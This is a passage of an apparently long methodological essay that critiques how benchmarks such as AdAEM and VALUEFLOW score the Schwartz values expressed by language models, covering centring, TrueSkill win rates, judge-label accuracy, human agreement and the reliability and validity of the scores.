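|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 32.5% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 47.5% |

Every model now seems to favour security over tradition. But the models' ranking on security is still correct, which is why comparing models on a single value is appealing.

### Centring

A judge can also be too generous to one model. If a model writes in a lofty style, for example, GPT-4o might find more values of every kind in its responses. Psychologists have a similar problem with people who rate every value as very important. They often deal with it by centring, which means subtracting a person's average rating from each of their ratings. For a model, the calculation is:

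centred score = share for the value − average share across all ten values

Centring gives the same security score, +10 points, to a model with a 30% share for security and an average of 20% across values as to one with a 50% share and an average of 40%. This corrects an error if the second model's shares are higher only because the judge applied labels too readily, but it removes a real difference if that model's responses each express more values.

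Centred scores always add up to zero, so a change in one value affects all the others. Suppose a new version of a model appeals to security in 50% of its responses instead of 30%, and nothing else changes. Its average across the ten values rises by 2 points, so its centred scores for the other nine each fall by 2 points.

A negative centred score means only that a value scored below the model's own average. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) reports both positive and negative scores, as centring would produce. Under one prompt, Gemini Pro scored 1.52 for the caring part of benevolence and −0.49 for societal security, while people averaged 0.79 and 0.32. If these scores are centred, the −0.49 doesn't mean that Gemini Pro opposed societal security.

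Centring also does not correct the classifier's mistake about security. With only the two values in the table, model A's average is 21.25%, so its centred scores are +11.25 for security and −11.25 for tradition, when both should be zero.

Centring doesn't change how widely scores spread, so scores on different scales also need rescaling. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* rescales its questionnaire results to run from 0 to 1 because the original questionnaires have different ranges.

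### Models as players

*AdAEM* scores models by comparing them with one another. It uses TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft Research developed to match players on Xbox Live. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel present it as a generalisation of Elo, the chess rating system. TrueSkill gives each player a mean, which is the current estimate of their skill, and a standard deviation, which is the uncertainty in that estimate.

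In *AdAEM*, the players are language models and "skill" is the tendency to express a particular value. The ranking works like this:

1. All the models answer the same question, and the union rule gives each response its value labels.
2. For one value, the models that expressed it form one group and the rest form another.
3. TrueSkill treats this as a match won by the group that expressed the value. It raises the means of the winners and lowers those of the losers.
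4. The researchers repeat this for every question and value, so each model ends up with ten separate ratings.
5. For each value, they calculate the probability that a model would beat each of the others. The average of these probabilities is its score.

In Lee's Python package *TrueSkill* (2018), two new players each start with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 25/3, or about 8.3. After one match, the winner's mean rises to 29.4, the loser's falls to 20.6, and both uncertainties fall to about 7.2. A surprising result moves the means further than an expected one.

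If every model expresses the value, or none does, there is no opposing group, so the question provides no information about that value. This is one reason *AdAEM* searches for questions that bring out different values in different models.

The size of the groups can also distort the ratings. Standard TrueSkill assumes that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, so it predicts that large teams will beat small ones. In Lee's example, a new player's mean rises to 33.7 after beating a team of two, instead of 29.4 after beating one player. If eight out of nine similarly rated models express a value, TrueSkill would hardly change anyone's rating, because it would have predicted their win. It would make a large update if only one model expressed the value, because it would have rated that result very unlikely. But models that express the same value are not cooperating, so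 there is no reason to add up their performances.

TrueSkill can weight players differently, for example when someone joins a game halfway through, and a researcher could use these weights to balance the groups. *AdAEM* refers to a "partial update" but doesn't report any weights, so it is unclear whether its ratings correct for group size.

The order of the questions may matter too. Players improve or get out of practice, so TrueSkill's standard settings add a little uncertainty before each match, which gives recent results more influence. A model that doesn't change during the test doesn't need this adjustment. By a rough calculation for two evenly matched models, the standard settings halve a result's influence after about 30 more matches. A rating based on thousands of questions would then depend mainly on the last few hundred at most. The table of settings in *AdAEM* doesn't include those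 for TrueSkill. A researcher can avoid the problem by setting the added uncertainty to zero.

### The win formula

*AdAEM* gives this formula for the probability that model i beats model j:

P(i beats j) = Φ((μi − μj) / √(2(β² + σi² + σj²)))

Here μ is a model's mean, σ is its uncertainty, and β is how much a model's performance varies from match to match. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, which is 0.5 when the means are equal.

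Suppose two models have means of 27 and 25 and uncertainties of 1, and β has its standard value of 25/6. Then β² is about 17.36, and the denominator is √(2 × (17.36 + 1 + 1)), or about 6.22. Dividing the difference in means, 2, by 6.22 gives about 0.32, so the first model's probability of beating the second is Φ(0.32), or about 0.63. If the first model has a 0.41 probability of beating a third one, its score is (0.63 + 0.41) / 2 = 0.52.

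In standard TrueSkill, only β² is doubled:

P(i beats j) = Φ((μi − μj) / √(2β² + σi² + σj²))

β² appears twice because there are two players. Each player's performance has variance β² around their skill, and the estimate of each skill has its own variance, σi² or σj². The variance of the difference in performance is therefore 2β² + σi² + σj². Herbrich and colleagues use the same sum in their formula for match quality, as does the code for win probabilities in Lee's *TrueSkill* package. *AdAEM*'s formula instead counts each model's uncertainty twice.

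The extra factor in the published formula makes almost no difference once the ratings have settled. In the worked case, the published formula gives 0.626 and the standard one gives 0.629. The difference is larger when ratings are uncertain. For two models with the starting uncertainty of 25/3 and means 5 points apart, the published formula gives 0.61 and the standard one gives 0.65. The extra factor pulls scores towards 0.5, but it doesn't change the order of models with equal uncertainties. The factor may be a misprint.

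### Which biases cancel out

Comparing scores removes a judge's bias only if the bias affects both sides of the comparison equally. Papers sometimes offer relative scores as a remedy for such bias. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, for instance, says that its analysis captures relative shifts in values "rather than stylistic bias".

Suppose one model appeals to security in 20% of its responses and another in 40%, independently of each other. With a perfect classifier, the second model would win 73% of the matches between them, not counting questions where both or neither express the value. If the classifier also labels 30% of the responses without security as expressing it, the labeled shares rise to 44% and 58%, and the second model wins 64% of the matches. A bias shared by all models therefore largely preserves their ranking, but the false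 labels shrink the differences between them.

A classifier bias that depends on a model's style doesn't cancel when models are compared. Suppose two models both appeal to security in 20% of their responses, but the classifier's false positive rate is 5% for one model's plain writing and 15% for the other's lofty writing. The classifier would find appeals to security in 24% and 32% of their responses, and the model with the lofty style would win about 60% of the matches. Adding more questions wouldn't correct the bias, and the false difference would look more certain because TrueSkill's uncertainty falls as results come in.

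Centring and win rates remove different errors:

| Judge's error | Share of responses | Centred share | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-assigns one value to all models | Remains | Remains | Largely cancels |
| Over-assigns all values to one model | Remains | Largely cancels | Remains |
| Over-assigns one value to one model | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Differences in length can cause the last two errors. *AdAEM* reduces this problem by using a fixed number of opinions, but the models can still differ in wording and tone. Comparing a model with itself under different conditions removes the effect of its style only if the style stays the same across those conditions.

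ETH SRI's *Polyrating*, a software library for rating language models, offers Elo, TrueSkill and a "bias-aware" system that tries to deal with bias directly. The inclusion of a bias-aware system suggests that ordinary ratings don't remove the judge's biases.

### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate doesn't show how often a model expresses a value. If one model appeals to hedonism in 2% of its responses and another in 1%, the first wins about two-thirds of their matches. It would win about the same share if the rates were 60% and 43%, even though both models would then appeal to hedonism regularly rather than almost never.

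We also can't use win rates to rank the values of a single model. In *AdAEM*'s tests, o3-mini had baseline scores of about 98 for tradition and 41 for security, but we can't conclude that it puts tradition before security. A model could get roughly these scores by appealing to tradition in 30% of its responses and to security in 70%, if the other models appealed to tradition in 1% and to security in 77%. *AdAEM* describes such scores as a model's priorities, which is misleading if "priorities" means the order of the model's own values.

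A model's score also depends on which models it is compared with. The model that scored 0.52 in the worked case had probabilities of 0.63 and 0.41 of beating its two rivals. If the researcher replaces the stronger rival with one that it beats with probability 0.85, its score becomes (0.63 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.74, even though its responses haven't changed.

A score based on the probability of winning a comparison doesn't show changes shared by all models. If one model's probability of winning is 0.63, its opponent's is 0.37, so the average score for each value is always 0.5. The average would stay at 0.5 even if every developer trained its models to appeal to security twice as often. A developer who wants to know whether a round of training changed a model should therefore keep the comparison set fixed and also report the share of responses that appeal to each value.

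### Rating texts or ranking them

The judge can also make comparisons earlier, while reading the texts. *VALUEFLOW* tested whether judges are more consistent when they rank texts than when they rate each one separately.

The researchers used 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values to compare several language models' ratings from −10 to 10 with scores derived from rankings. They also checked how both changed when they reworded the prompt, and measured agreement with human labels from the ValueNet dataset.

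| Measure | Ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance between models' scores for a text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Sign flips between models | 48% | 29% |
| Average change after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on the order of two texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

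A sign flip means that the models disagree about whether a text supports or opposes the value. Rankings did better on every measure, but 29% is still high for such a basic disagreement. Rankings also improved agreement with people much less than they improved agreement between models.

To turn rankings into scores, *VALUEFLOW* mostly has a judge choose between two texts at a time. It then fits a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each text a hidden strength θ and predicts the choices from these strengths:

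P(A ranks above B) = exp(θA) / (exp(θA) + exp(θB))

If A's strength is 1 point higher than B's, the judge should rank A first about 73% of the time. The researchers find the strengths that best fit all the choices, then convert them to the scale from −10 to 10. This puts the models' scores on a common scale, and each score draws on several comparisons. Some of the improvement over ratings may therefore come from rescaling and averaging rather than from better judgements.

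Rankings also have no natural zero. A judge can rank one criticism of security above another even if neither text supports security. *VALUEFLOW* balances supportive and opposing texts when it builds its database, which should help put zero near the middle.

Researchers can use the database to score new responses without comparing models directly. In the study's main experiments, the judge ranked each response alongside five database texts, chosen to cover the whole scale, and repeated this three times with different texts. The scores of the database texts stayed fixed, so adding another language model to the study wouldn't change the other models' scores. But the researchers fit the scale separately for each value and warn against comparing scores across values. If a response scores 6 for security and 4 for tradition, those scores don't show which value it supports more strongly.

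Twenty-five people also rated and ranked texts. On average, the database scores differed from the human ratings by 1.4 points, while direct ratings by four language models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points.

Evidence from a different task, judging research papers, is mixed. *From Replication to Redesign* found that comparing papers in pairs worked significantly better than rating them individually. But when Swiss Economics, a consultancy, evaluated an AI tool on papers from the ICLR 2026 conference, the tool's single scores matched expert judgements more closely than its rankings from pairwise comparisons, including one based on TrueSkill. Rankings may therefore help with some judgements more than others.

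Even for values, the results in *VALUEFLOW* don't directly support the ranking in *AdAEM*, where GPT-4o never compares two models' responses. If rewording the prompt changes GPT-4o's labels, the results of the matches change too.

To get the benefit of rankings, a researcher would have to show the judge two models' responses and ask which supports the value more. Nine models make 36 pairs, so each question would take 360 judgements for ten values, compared with 270 for labelling three opinions per model. With 20 models, the numbers would be 1,900 and 600, and comparing each response with a few fixed texts would take fewer judgements than comparing every pair.

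## How well labels agree with human judgement

Shares, centred scores and win rates are all calculated from a judge model's labels, so errors in the labels affect all three. Published checks on value labels range from over 90% accuracy to a correlation of only 0.17 with human ratings. Much of that spread comes from differences in the texts the researchers chose and the labelling task they gave the judge.

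### A test without the hard cases

*AdAEM* tested GPT-4o on two sets of labelled texts. The first set consists of opinions extracted from the answers of models such as Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen1.5 32B to questions that aren't in the benchmark. Other models, including o1, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-72B, labelled these opinions using the same form of prompt as GPT-4o. The researchers filtered the results by the models' confidence and votes, and checked the labels of the remaining 1,920 cases by hand. The second set has about 14,000 cases from ValueNet, *Value FULCRA* and the Reddit data of Borenstein and colleagues.

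| Test | GPT-4o, first metric | GPT-4o, second metric | GPT-4o mini, first metric | GPT-4o mini, second metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions like those in the benchmark | 92.92 | 93.08 | 92.60 | 93.11 |
| Other datasets | 87.26 | 86.89 | 87.57 | 86.82 |

Neither the paper's table nor its description of the test names the two metrics. Accuracy and F1 would be the usual pair. If that is what they are, we can work out roughly how often "Yes" was the right answer, because F1 ignores correct "No" answers:

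F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + errors)

GPT-4o's error rate of 7.08% and F1 of 0.9308 imply that it correctly marked "Yes" in about 48% of cases (TP). Some or all of its errors may be "Yes" cases that it missed, so the right answer was "Yes" in 48% to 55% of the test cases.

In actual use, "Yes" is much rarer. Suppose an opinion expresses one of the ten values and GPT-4o is right 93% of the time on each. It will average 0.93 correct labels and 9 × 0.07 = 0.63 false ones, so only 60% of its labels will be right, even before the union rule adds up the errors from three opinions. In a test that was half "Yes", 93% of them would have been right. (If the two metrics are precision and recall instead, we can't recover the balance of the test.)

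The filtering also makes the test easier than real use. It removes the opinions on which the labelling models disagreed or were uncertain, and GPT-4o is most likely to get those same opinions wrong. If 70% of opinions were clear, and GPT-4o labelled 97% of those and 75% of the rest correctly, its accuracy on all opinions would be about 90%, but a test on the clear ones alone would give 97%. Checking the remaining labels by hand doesn't correct this, because the unclear cases are already gone.

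The labelling models could also share GPT-4o's mistakes. If they all label any mention of money as "power", their labels will match and the case will pass the filter. Only the check by hand could catch this, and the paper doesn't report how many people checked the labels or how many labels they changed.

The second set is probably a better guide to GPT-4o's limits because its labels come from other research groups. Again assuming the first number is accuracy, GPT-4o's error rate is nearly 13% on this set, compared with 7% on the first. But the filter may not be the only reason for the gap, since Reddit posts and the other texts in this set also differ from the short, orderly opinions in the first.

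### Values in single sentences

Researchers who keep the unclear cases get much lower scores. Yeste and Rosso used encoders to detect the 19 refined values in single sentences from news articles and party manifestos, the same task as in Touché's 2024 competition (ValueEval'24). Their best macro-F1, 0.33, beat the best official English entry. But a classifier would get the same score if it found only a third of the sentences expressing each value and was right about a third of the sentences it labelled with that value.

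Yeste and Rosso point out that sentences often only hint at a value, and identifying it may require the surrounding text. The English sentences were also machine translations, which may have made some hints less clear.

Similar values are hard to tell apart too, but part of the difficulty must lie in recognising that a sentence expresses a value at all. If classifiers only confused neighbours on the circle, merging the values into broad groups would eliminate most of the errors. When Yeste and Rosso tried such groups in their later study, macro-F1 reached only 0.58 even for the easiest pair, growth and self-protection, which divides the circle roughly in half.

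These results don't show how well GPT-4o labels the opinions in *AdAEM*. Yeste and Rosso used only models that fit on one consumer graphics card, and a point with its own justification should be easier to label than an isolated sentence from a manifesto. The tests differ so much that a score of 93 on one and 0.33 on the other could both be accurate.

### Which values models confuse

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Each model was asked to name the value that each text expressed most clearly, followed by two alternatives. The main results cover only 20 models because one often failed to answer in the required format.

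These models' first choice was right 68.3% of the time, and the right value was among their three choices 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, had a first choice that was right 85.9% of the time.

In about half of the errors (50.9%), the model chose a neighbour of the right value on the circle. To test whether this was more than chance, the researchers shuffled each model's wrong labels among its errors, which preserved how often it wrongly chose each label. Only 24.4% of the shuffled errors were between neighbours. When a model chose a neighbour of the right value, it listed the right one second or third 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for other errors. The models often seemed to place a text in roughly the right part of the circle but put the wrong value first.

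The models confused stimulation and hedonism in both directions, but the other confusions in this table ran mainly one way:

| Right value | Wrong label | How often | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Errors that go in one direction are worse for anyone who adds up labels, because they don't cancel out. Models labelled demands for fairness to everyone as kindness to particular people, and correctly identified only 47.5% of the universalism texts. Across all the texts, the models' labels overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

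The errors also varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B mistook hedonism for stimulation in 71% of cases, while Granite-3.3-8B made the opposite mistake in 66%. With SOLAR as the judge, a chatbot that often appeals to pleasure would appear to value novelty instead.

This task is in some ways harder than *AdAEM*'s. The models had to choose a single main value from a list of names without definitions, whereas in *AdAEM* GPT-4o is given definitions and can answer "Yes" to both universalism and benevolence. If both labels were allowed here, some of the errors in the table would disappear, while others would remain as a missing label, an extra label or both.

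In another respect it is easier, because Chetvergov and colleagues also filtered their texts. They started with 43,165 texts labelled by both ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini. The two models chose the same value for only 34% of them. GPT-4.1-mini found no value in about 19% and chose a different value for the remaining 47%. The researchers kept only the texts on which the models agreed, then took the 100 with the highest scores for each value, limiting how many could come from one source. So the 68.3% comes from unusually clear texts. *AdAEM*'s filter may have removed fewer cases, but a filter of this kind can remove about two-thirds of the texts.

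### Whether there is one right label

Two people, given definitions and examples, also labelled each of the 1,000 Russian texts. Both chose the same value as the two labelling models for 611 texts, one did for 339, and neither did for 50. Even after the filtering, the two people agreed with each other on only 62.4% of the texts, a kappa of 0.58.

In those cases, usually one person agreed with the models and the other chose a different value. The two people chose the same alternative for only 13 texts, and we would expect more such agreement if the models' label were simply wrong. Many of these texts probably support more than one reading, and people had to pick between them because they were told to choose a single value.

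Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, let people report several values at once and still found little agreement. They collected 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts from X from 1,079 people in the United States. In each annotation, one person rated one post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 refined values. Participants first completed a short training and passed a test on four posts.

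The researchers measured agreement by calculating the rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post across the 19 values. The correlation averaged 0.20, where 1 means both people put the values in the same order and about 0 means their orders were unrelated.

One post read "Not all disabilities are visible!" Everyone who rated it thought it strongly expressed universal concern and didn't express tradition. They were divided over humility, which some found in the implied advice not to judge people too quickly. It's hard to say that either group misread the post.

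The correlation makes agreement look worse than it is. If one person sees only a trace of humility in a post and another sees only a trace of caring, they agree on 17 of the 19 values, but their correlation is about −0.05. When both give every value a zero, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined and the researchers had to exclude the pair. The rating procedure may also have added to the disagreement. People rated broad groups of values first and saw the narrower values only in groups they had marked as present, so one disagreement about a group could become several. Epstein and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound, useful mainly for comparing one rater or model with another.

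Some of the disagreement came from the raters' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and personal security, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Annotators with similar priorities could therefore agree closely with each other and still differ from other readers.

### Predicting what each reader will see

If readers differ in regular ways, researchers can try to train a classifier to predict the differences instead of averaging them. Epstein and colleagues built such a classifier in two stages. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts that people had largely agreed on how to rate. They then trained one model per value to adjust GPT-4o's ratings to a particular person, using that person's answers to 25 calibration questions.

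To choose the questions, they had 51 people rate the same 30 posts and looked for patterns in how people's ratings differed from the average. The 25 strongest patterns accounted for 86% of the disagreement, and each supplied one question. With 51 people there can be at most 50 such patterns, so needing half of them suggests that readers don't fall neatly into a few groups.

On posts that the models hadn't seen, these were the average correlations with one person's ratings:

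| Ratings compared with that person's | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt only | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 0.294 |
| Personalised classifier | 0.334 |

The personalised classifier agreed with people 66% better, in relative terms, than they agreed with one another. Most of the improvement over the prompted model came from fine-tuning, which added 0.13, compared with 0.04 from personalisation. Personalisation also requires each reader to answer 25 questions. The largest changes it made were to humility, caring and dependability, the values on which people differed most.

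A label tailored to one reader is less useful for comparing language models. Someone comparing models could instead predict the ratings of many readers and report how many would see a value in a response. Reporting that seven in ten readers would see security in a response is more informative than giving it a label of 1, and it doesn't treat the other three as wrong.

### Beating a single annotator

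Epstein and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned GPT-4o came closer to the consensus than individual annotators did. On the scale from 0 to 6, its average distance from the consensus was 0.76, while a single annotator's distance from the other annotators' average was 1.11.

Predicting the average rating more accurately than individual annotators is useful for anyone who wants average ratings, but it doesn't mean that the model understands the posts better than people do. Suppose six people rate a post for humility, and three give it 0 while three give it 4. A model that answers 2, the average, has no error, while each person is 2.4 points from the average of the other five. None of the six would accept the model's answer, but it has the lower error because it can aim for the middle while the annotators report what they see.

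The claim also applies only to the fine-tuned model. GPT-4o with just a prompt, which is how *AdAEM* uses it, agreed with people less than they agreed with each other (0.165 against 0.201). In that test GPT-4o rated posts on 19 values at once, whereas in *AdAEM* it answers yes or no about one value, so the result is a reason for caution about prompted judges but doesn't measure how well *AdAEM*'s judge agrees with people.

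The agreement figures in the value-confusion study could mislead in a similar way, because two models supplied the reference labels. Gemma-4-26B matched those labels 85.9% of the time, while human annotators matched them 78.1% of the time. A model that labels texts as those two models do has an advantage over a person who doesn't, whether or not its labels are better.

### Stance labels and fair comparisons

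Stance labels on model-written text have higher agreement with human judgement. GPT-4o matched the researchers 92% of the time in *Value Drifts* (2025), and the rank correlation between judge and annotators was 0.83 in *ValueFlow* (2026).

The gap between the 92% for stances and the 68.3% for Schwartz values doesn't show how much easier stances are to label, because the two tasks have different rates of chance agreement. If half of the responses express support, 30% are neutral and 20% express opposition, two annotators who label at random at those rates will agree 38% of the time. With ten equally common values, they will agree only 10% of the time.

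Yes/no accuracy is also misleading because it can be high even when a judge labels texts poorly. If each text expresses one of ten values, a judge that always answers "No" is right 90% of the time. A judge that is right 93% of the time on each value, with independent errors, gets all ten values right for only 48% of texts, or 25% if there are 19 values.

| Task | Published result | Result with no skill |
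|---|---|---|
| Choose one of three stances | 92% accuracy | 38% at the rates above |
| Choose one of ten values | 68.3% accuracy | 10% |
| Answer yes or no for each of ten values | About 93, probably accuracy | 50% if half the answers are "Yes", 90% if a tenth are |
| Find each of 19 values in a sentence | 0.33 macro-F1 | 0 for always answering "No" |

Kappa removes some of this difference. At the assumed rates, 92% agreement on stances corresponds to a kappa of about 0.87, well above the 0.58 between two people choosing among ten values. This supports the view that stances are easier to label, but the stances and values were labelled on different texts. Measuring how much easier would require labelling both on the same responses.

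It is most useful to compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, on the same texts and with the same measure. In *Whose Values?*, the prompted GPT-4o agrees with people somewhat less than they agree with each other. The same is true of *ValueJudge*, with a kappa of about 0.62 against 0.81 between its annotators, though those two figures may come from different texts.

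*AdAEM* reports no human value labels to compare with GPT-4o's. Its kappa of 0.93 measures how closely two graduate students agreed when they rated the quality of 50 pairs of questions.

Results on human writing may not carry over to model output either. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), language models labelled the values in 588 morals that people had drawn from stories and 392 that Gemini and GPT-4o had drawn. Gemini assigned values much more freely than the other labelling model, but both found values more often in the model-written morals. The researchers suggest that models may state common values more explicitly. If so, chatbot responses should be easier to label than posts or manifestos, and the low scores above underestimate how accurately they can be labelled. But the labelling models may also read values into polished, earnest prose where a human reader would not. Both explanations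 predict the same labels from a model, so people would need to label both sets of morals to distinguish between them.

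## How stable and valid the resulting scores are

A model's score draws on thousands of labels, so it can be much steadier than any one of them. But a steady score can still be wrong if the judge keeps making the same mistake.

Researchers check a score's reliability (how closely repeated measurements agree) separately from its validity (whether it measures the value it is named after). They can compare scores across different questions or reworded prompts, or change the model in a known way and check whether the scores change accordingly.

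### Five parts of one question set

The researchers behind *AdAEM* split their questions at random into five parts and ran the evaluation separately on each. They report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90. Alpha measures how well the parts agree, and if they have a similar spread of scores, it depends only on the number of parts (k) and the average correlation between them (r):

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

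With five parts, an alpha of 0.90 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.64 between parts. Alpha is higher because it describes the five parts together.

A correlation of 0.64 is lower than we might expect from parts this large. If the researchers divided the whole set, each part had about 2,460 questions, enough that chance should have little effect on the scores. The rating system may be the reason, because with TrueSkill's standard settings a rating depends mainly on the last few hundred questions, so most of the questions in each part would hardly count.

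The researchers also report a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.28, but they don't say which scores it describes. If it describes how much one model's score varies between parts, a model averaging 50 would typically score about 14 points above or below that on any single part. Its average across all five parts would still be uncertain by about 6 points, so small gaps between models would mean little. If it describes how much the models differ from one another, it doesn't measure consistency.

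Alpha also can't detect errors that the classifier repeats across parts. The same classifier labels all five parts, so if it labels one model's lofty prose with the value "security" too often, it will do so in every part. All five parts will then show the same false difference between models, and alpha will be high.

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* compares the consistency of language models and people. Single opinions matched their author's overall result 86.8% of the time for models and 86.6% of the time for the writers of 791 blogs, so by this measure models are about as consistent as people.

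*AdAEM* collects a stance with every response but reports no alpha for stance-based scores, so we can't tell whether their alpha would be above or below 0.90. Even a high alpha wouldn't show that these scores measure values, because a model that agrees with almost everything would get very consistent scores that reflect its tendency to agree.

### Asking again and rewording

*AdAEM* uses one response per question. To check whether one is enough, the researchers sampled several responses from DeepSeek-v3 to each of 800 questions and had GPT-4o mini label them. The responses were very similar in meaning (0.95 on a scale where 1 is identical), and their labels had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.86. Jaccard similarity is the number of labels two responses share divided by the number found in either.

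Suppose each response has about three labels. Swapping one label for another gives a similarity of 2/4, or 0.5, and adding one gives 3/4, or 0.75. If repeats never differ by more than one such change, an average of 0.86 means that between a quarter and just over half of them differ. That much variation is large for a single response but matters much less over thousands of questions.

But repeating a prompt doesn't show what happens when its wording changes. Concern about this goes back at least to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Röttger and colleagues. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* cites that paper as evidence that models answer differently when they have to choose an option than when they can write freely, and that their answers are sensitive to small changes in context. Wright and colleagues later found the same kind of shift in Llama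 3.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (September 2026) tested a stronger change of wording on ten models. In one prompt, the models were told that proponents consider a value essential for social progress and were asked for its benefits. In the other, they were told that critics consider it harmful and were asked for its downsides. GPT-4o then rated the attitude each answer expressed toward the value, from −2 to +2.

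Under the critical prompt, the ratings for six values, including tradition and achievement, were negative for all ten models. Self-direction and universalism had the highest averages, at +0.57 and +0.79. Benevolence (+0.24) and security (+0.03) were close to neutral. Power and conformity stayed slightly negative even when the prompt asked for their benefits.

These prompts ask for different things, so the change in direction doesn't show that the models are unstable, as a change after a harmless paraphrase would. But the test shows why we need care when comparing the stability of the two kinds of label. *AdAEM*'s judge could give the same label to an answer about the benefits of tradition and one about its downsides, because both are about tradition. That label would look stable only because it leaves out the direction.

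In a check closer to ordinary rewording, the study's researchers also put Qwen3-Max under pressure to choose between two values, using prompts of low, standard and high urgency. At each urgency level, they measured how far each value's priority moved from its level without pressure. The average correlation between the three sets of shifts was 0.84, and the lowest, between low and standard urgency, was 0.74.

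The general pattern therefore didn't depend on one wording, at least for this model. But the correlations are probably a little too high, because the researchers subtracted the same baseline from all three sets. If the baseline score for security happened to be too low, security would appear to rise in all three.

Rewording the judge's prompt can also change a score, even when the tested model's answers stay the same. *VALUEFLOW* found sizeable changes of this kind in ratings of value intensity, so a full test would have to include rewordings of both the judge's prompt and the tested model's prompt.

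### Telling a model what to value

For a score to be valid, it should move when the model's expressed values move. *AdAEM*'s researchers tested this by telling o3-mini that it was an expert in Schwartz values and was designed to reflect a particular one. They repeated the test for all ten values:

| Value in the instruction | Score before | Score after | Average for opposing values after |
|---|---|---|---|
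| Self-direction | 88.1 | 100.0 | 44.3 |
| Stimulation | 99.6 | 100.0 | 53.1 |
| Hedonism | 76.8 | 99.2 | 35.2 |
| Achievement | 88.3 | 100.0 | 26.1 |
| Power | 76.2 | 100.0 | 17.7 |
| Security | 41.0 | 93.5 | 36.5 |
| Conformity | 68.7 | 100.0 | 26.1 |
| Tradition | 98.4 | 95.1 | 42.9 |
| Benevolence | 73.1 | 98.6 | 56.1 |
| Universalism | 54.4 | 100.0 | 59.3 |

The average score for the instructed value rose from 76.5 to 98.6, and the average for opposing values fell from 76.1 to 40.6. Security is the most convincing case because its low starting score left plenty of room to rise.

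The tradition score fell from 98.4 to 95.1 instead of rising, but the drop is small enough to be ordinary variation between runs. Because o3-mini already scored near the top for both tradition and stimulation, those scores had little room to rise, and the test provides almost no information about either value.

The starting scores are win rates, so the average model scores 50 on every value, but o3-mini scored above 50 on nine of the ten before it received any instruction. Its opinions may appeal to more values than those of other models, or GPT-4o may assign labels more readily to its style of writing. The priming test can't distinguish these explanations because it compares o3-mini only with itself.

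The researchers also report that the average score for values in the same group as the instructed one rose from 76.1 to 85.2, and take this as evidence that the benchmark detects related values. But their table gives these averages if the instructed value is counted as part of its own group and hedonism is grouped with achievement and power. Without the instructed value, the average for the rest of the group rises from 75.9 to 76.9, so nearly all of the reported rise comes from the value that o3-mini was told to reflect.

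The fall in opposing values is stronger evidence. Each response has only three opinions, so a model that uses them to express one value has less room for any other. But that limit alone should have lowered the scores of neighbouring values too, and on average they didn't fall. The scores therefore seem to follow Schwartz's circle to some extent, though a judge that confuses neighbouring values would also help to keep the neighbours' scores up.

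The test's main weakness is that the instruction names the value. If o3-mini starts an opinion with "Tradition:", the judge can identify the value from that word rather than from the argument. The test would be harder if the instruction described someone who cares about old customs without using the word "tradition". Researchers could also tell the model to argue against tradition. A useful measure of support for tradition should then fall, while *AdAEM*'s label could rise because the responses would discuss tradition more.

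The 2026 value-conflict study used roles in this way. In one dilemma, an athlete is about to break a record when a rival collapses. The models answered as someone focused on records, as someone who puts compassion above victory, or without a role. In 93 of 100 cases (ten models and ten values), the score for a value was highest in the role that favoured it and lowest in the role that opposed it. The average gap between those two roles was 2.46 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

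Some of these role descriptions name the value or nearly do, but the opposing roles at least show that the score can fall as well as rise. Stance scores also change with the assigned role, as Mixtral's did when Wright and colleagues gave it political personas.

All these tests change the prompt. A change in training would be closer to what developers want to detect. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* includes one small example, a comparison of Qwen2.5-32B before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. When asked about the downsides of power, the tuned model was more critical (−1.35 against −0.67), and it defended universalism more strongly (+0.58 against +0.15). The scores clearly differ between the two versions, but nobody knew in advance what the difference should be, so we can't check whether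 the scores measured it correctly.

### *AdAEM* and older questionnaires

*AdAEM* argues that older benchmarks hide differences between models. On these benchmarks, almost every model scores well on almost every value, even though some of the values conflict. GPT-4 and the Chinese model GLM-4 also get nearly the same profile, which *AdAEM* considers implausible given the models' different cultural backgrounds.

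The conflict between values is a good reason to distrust uniformly high scores. The similarity of GPT-4 and GLM-4 is a weaker reason, since two models trained on overlapping text to be helpful assistants may well express similar values. *AdAEM* searches for questions that divide the models and then scores the models against one another, so it is bound to find differences. Larger gaps between models therefore can't show that it is more accurate.

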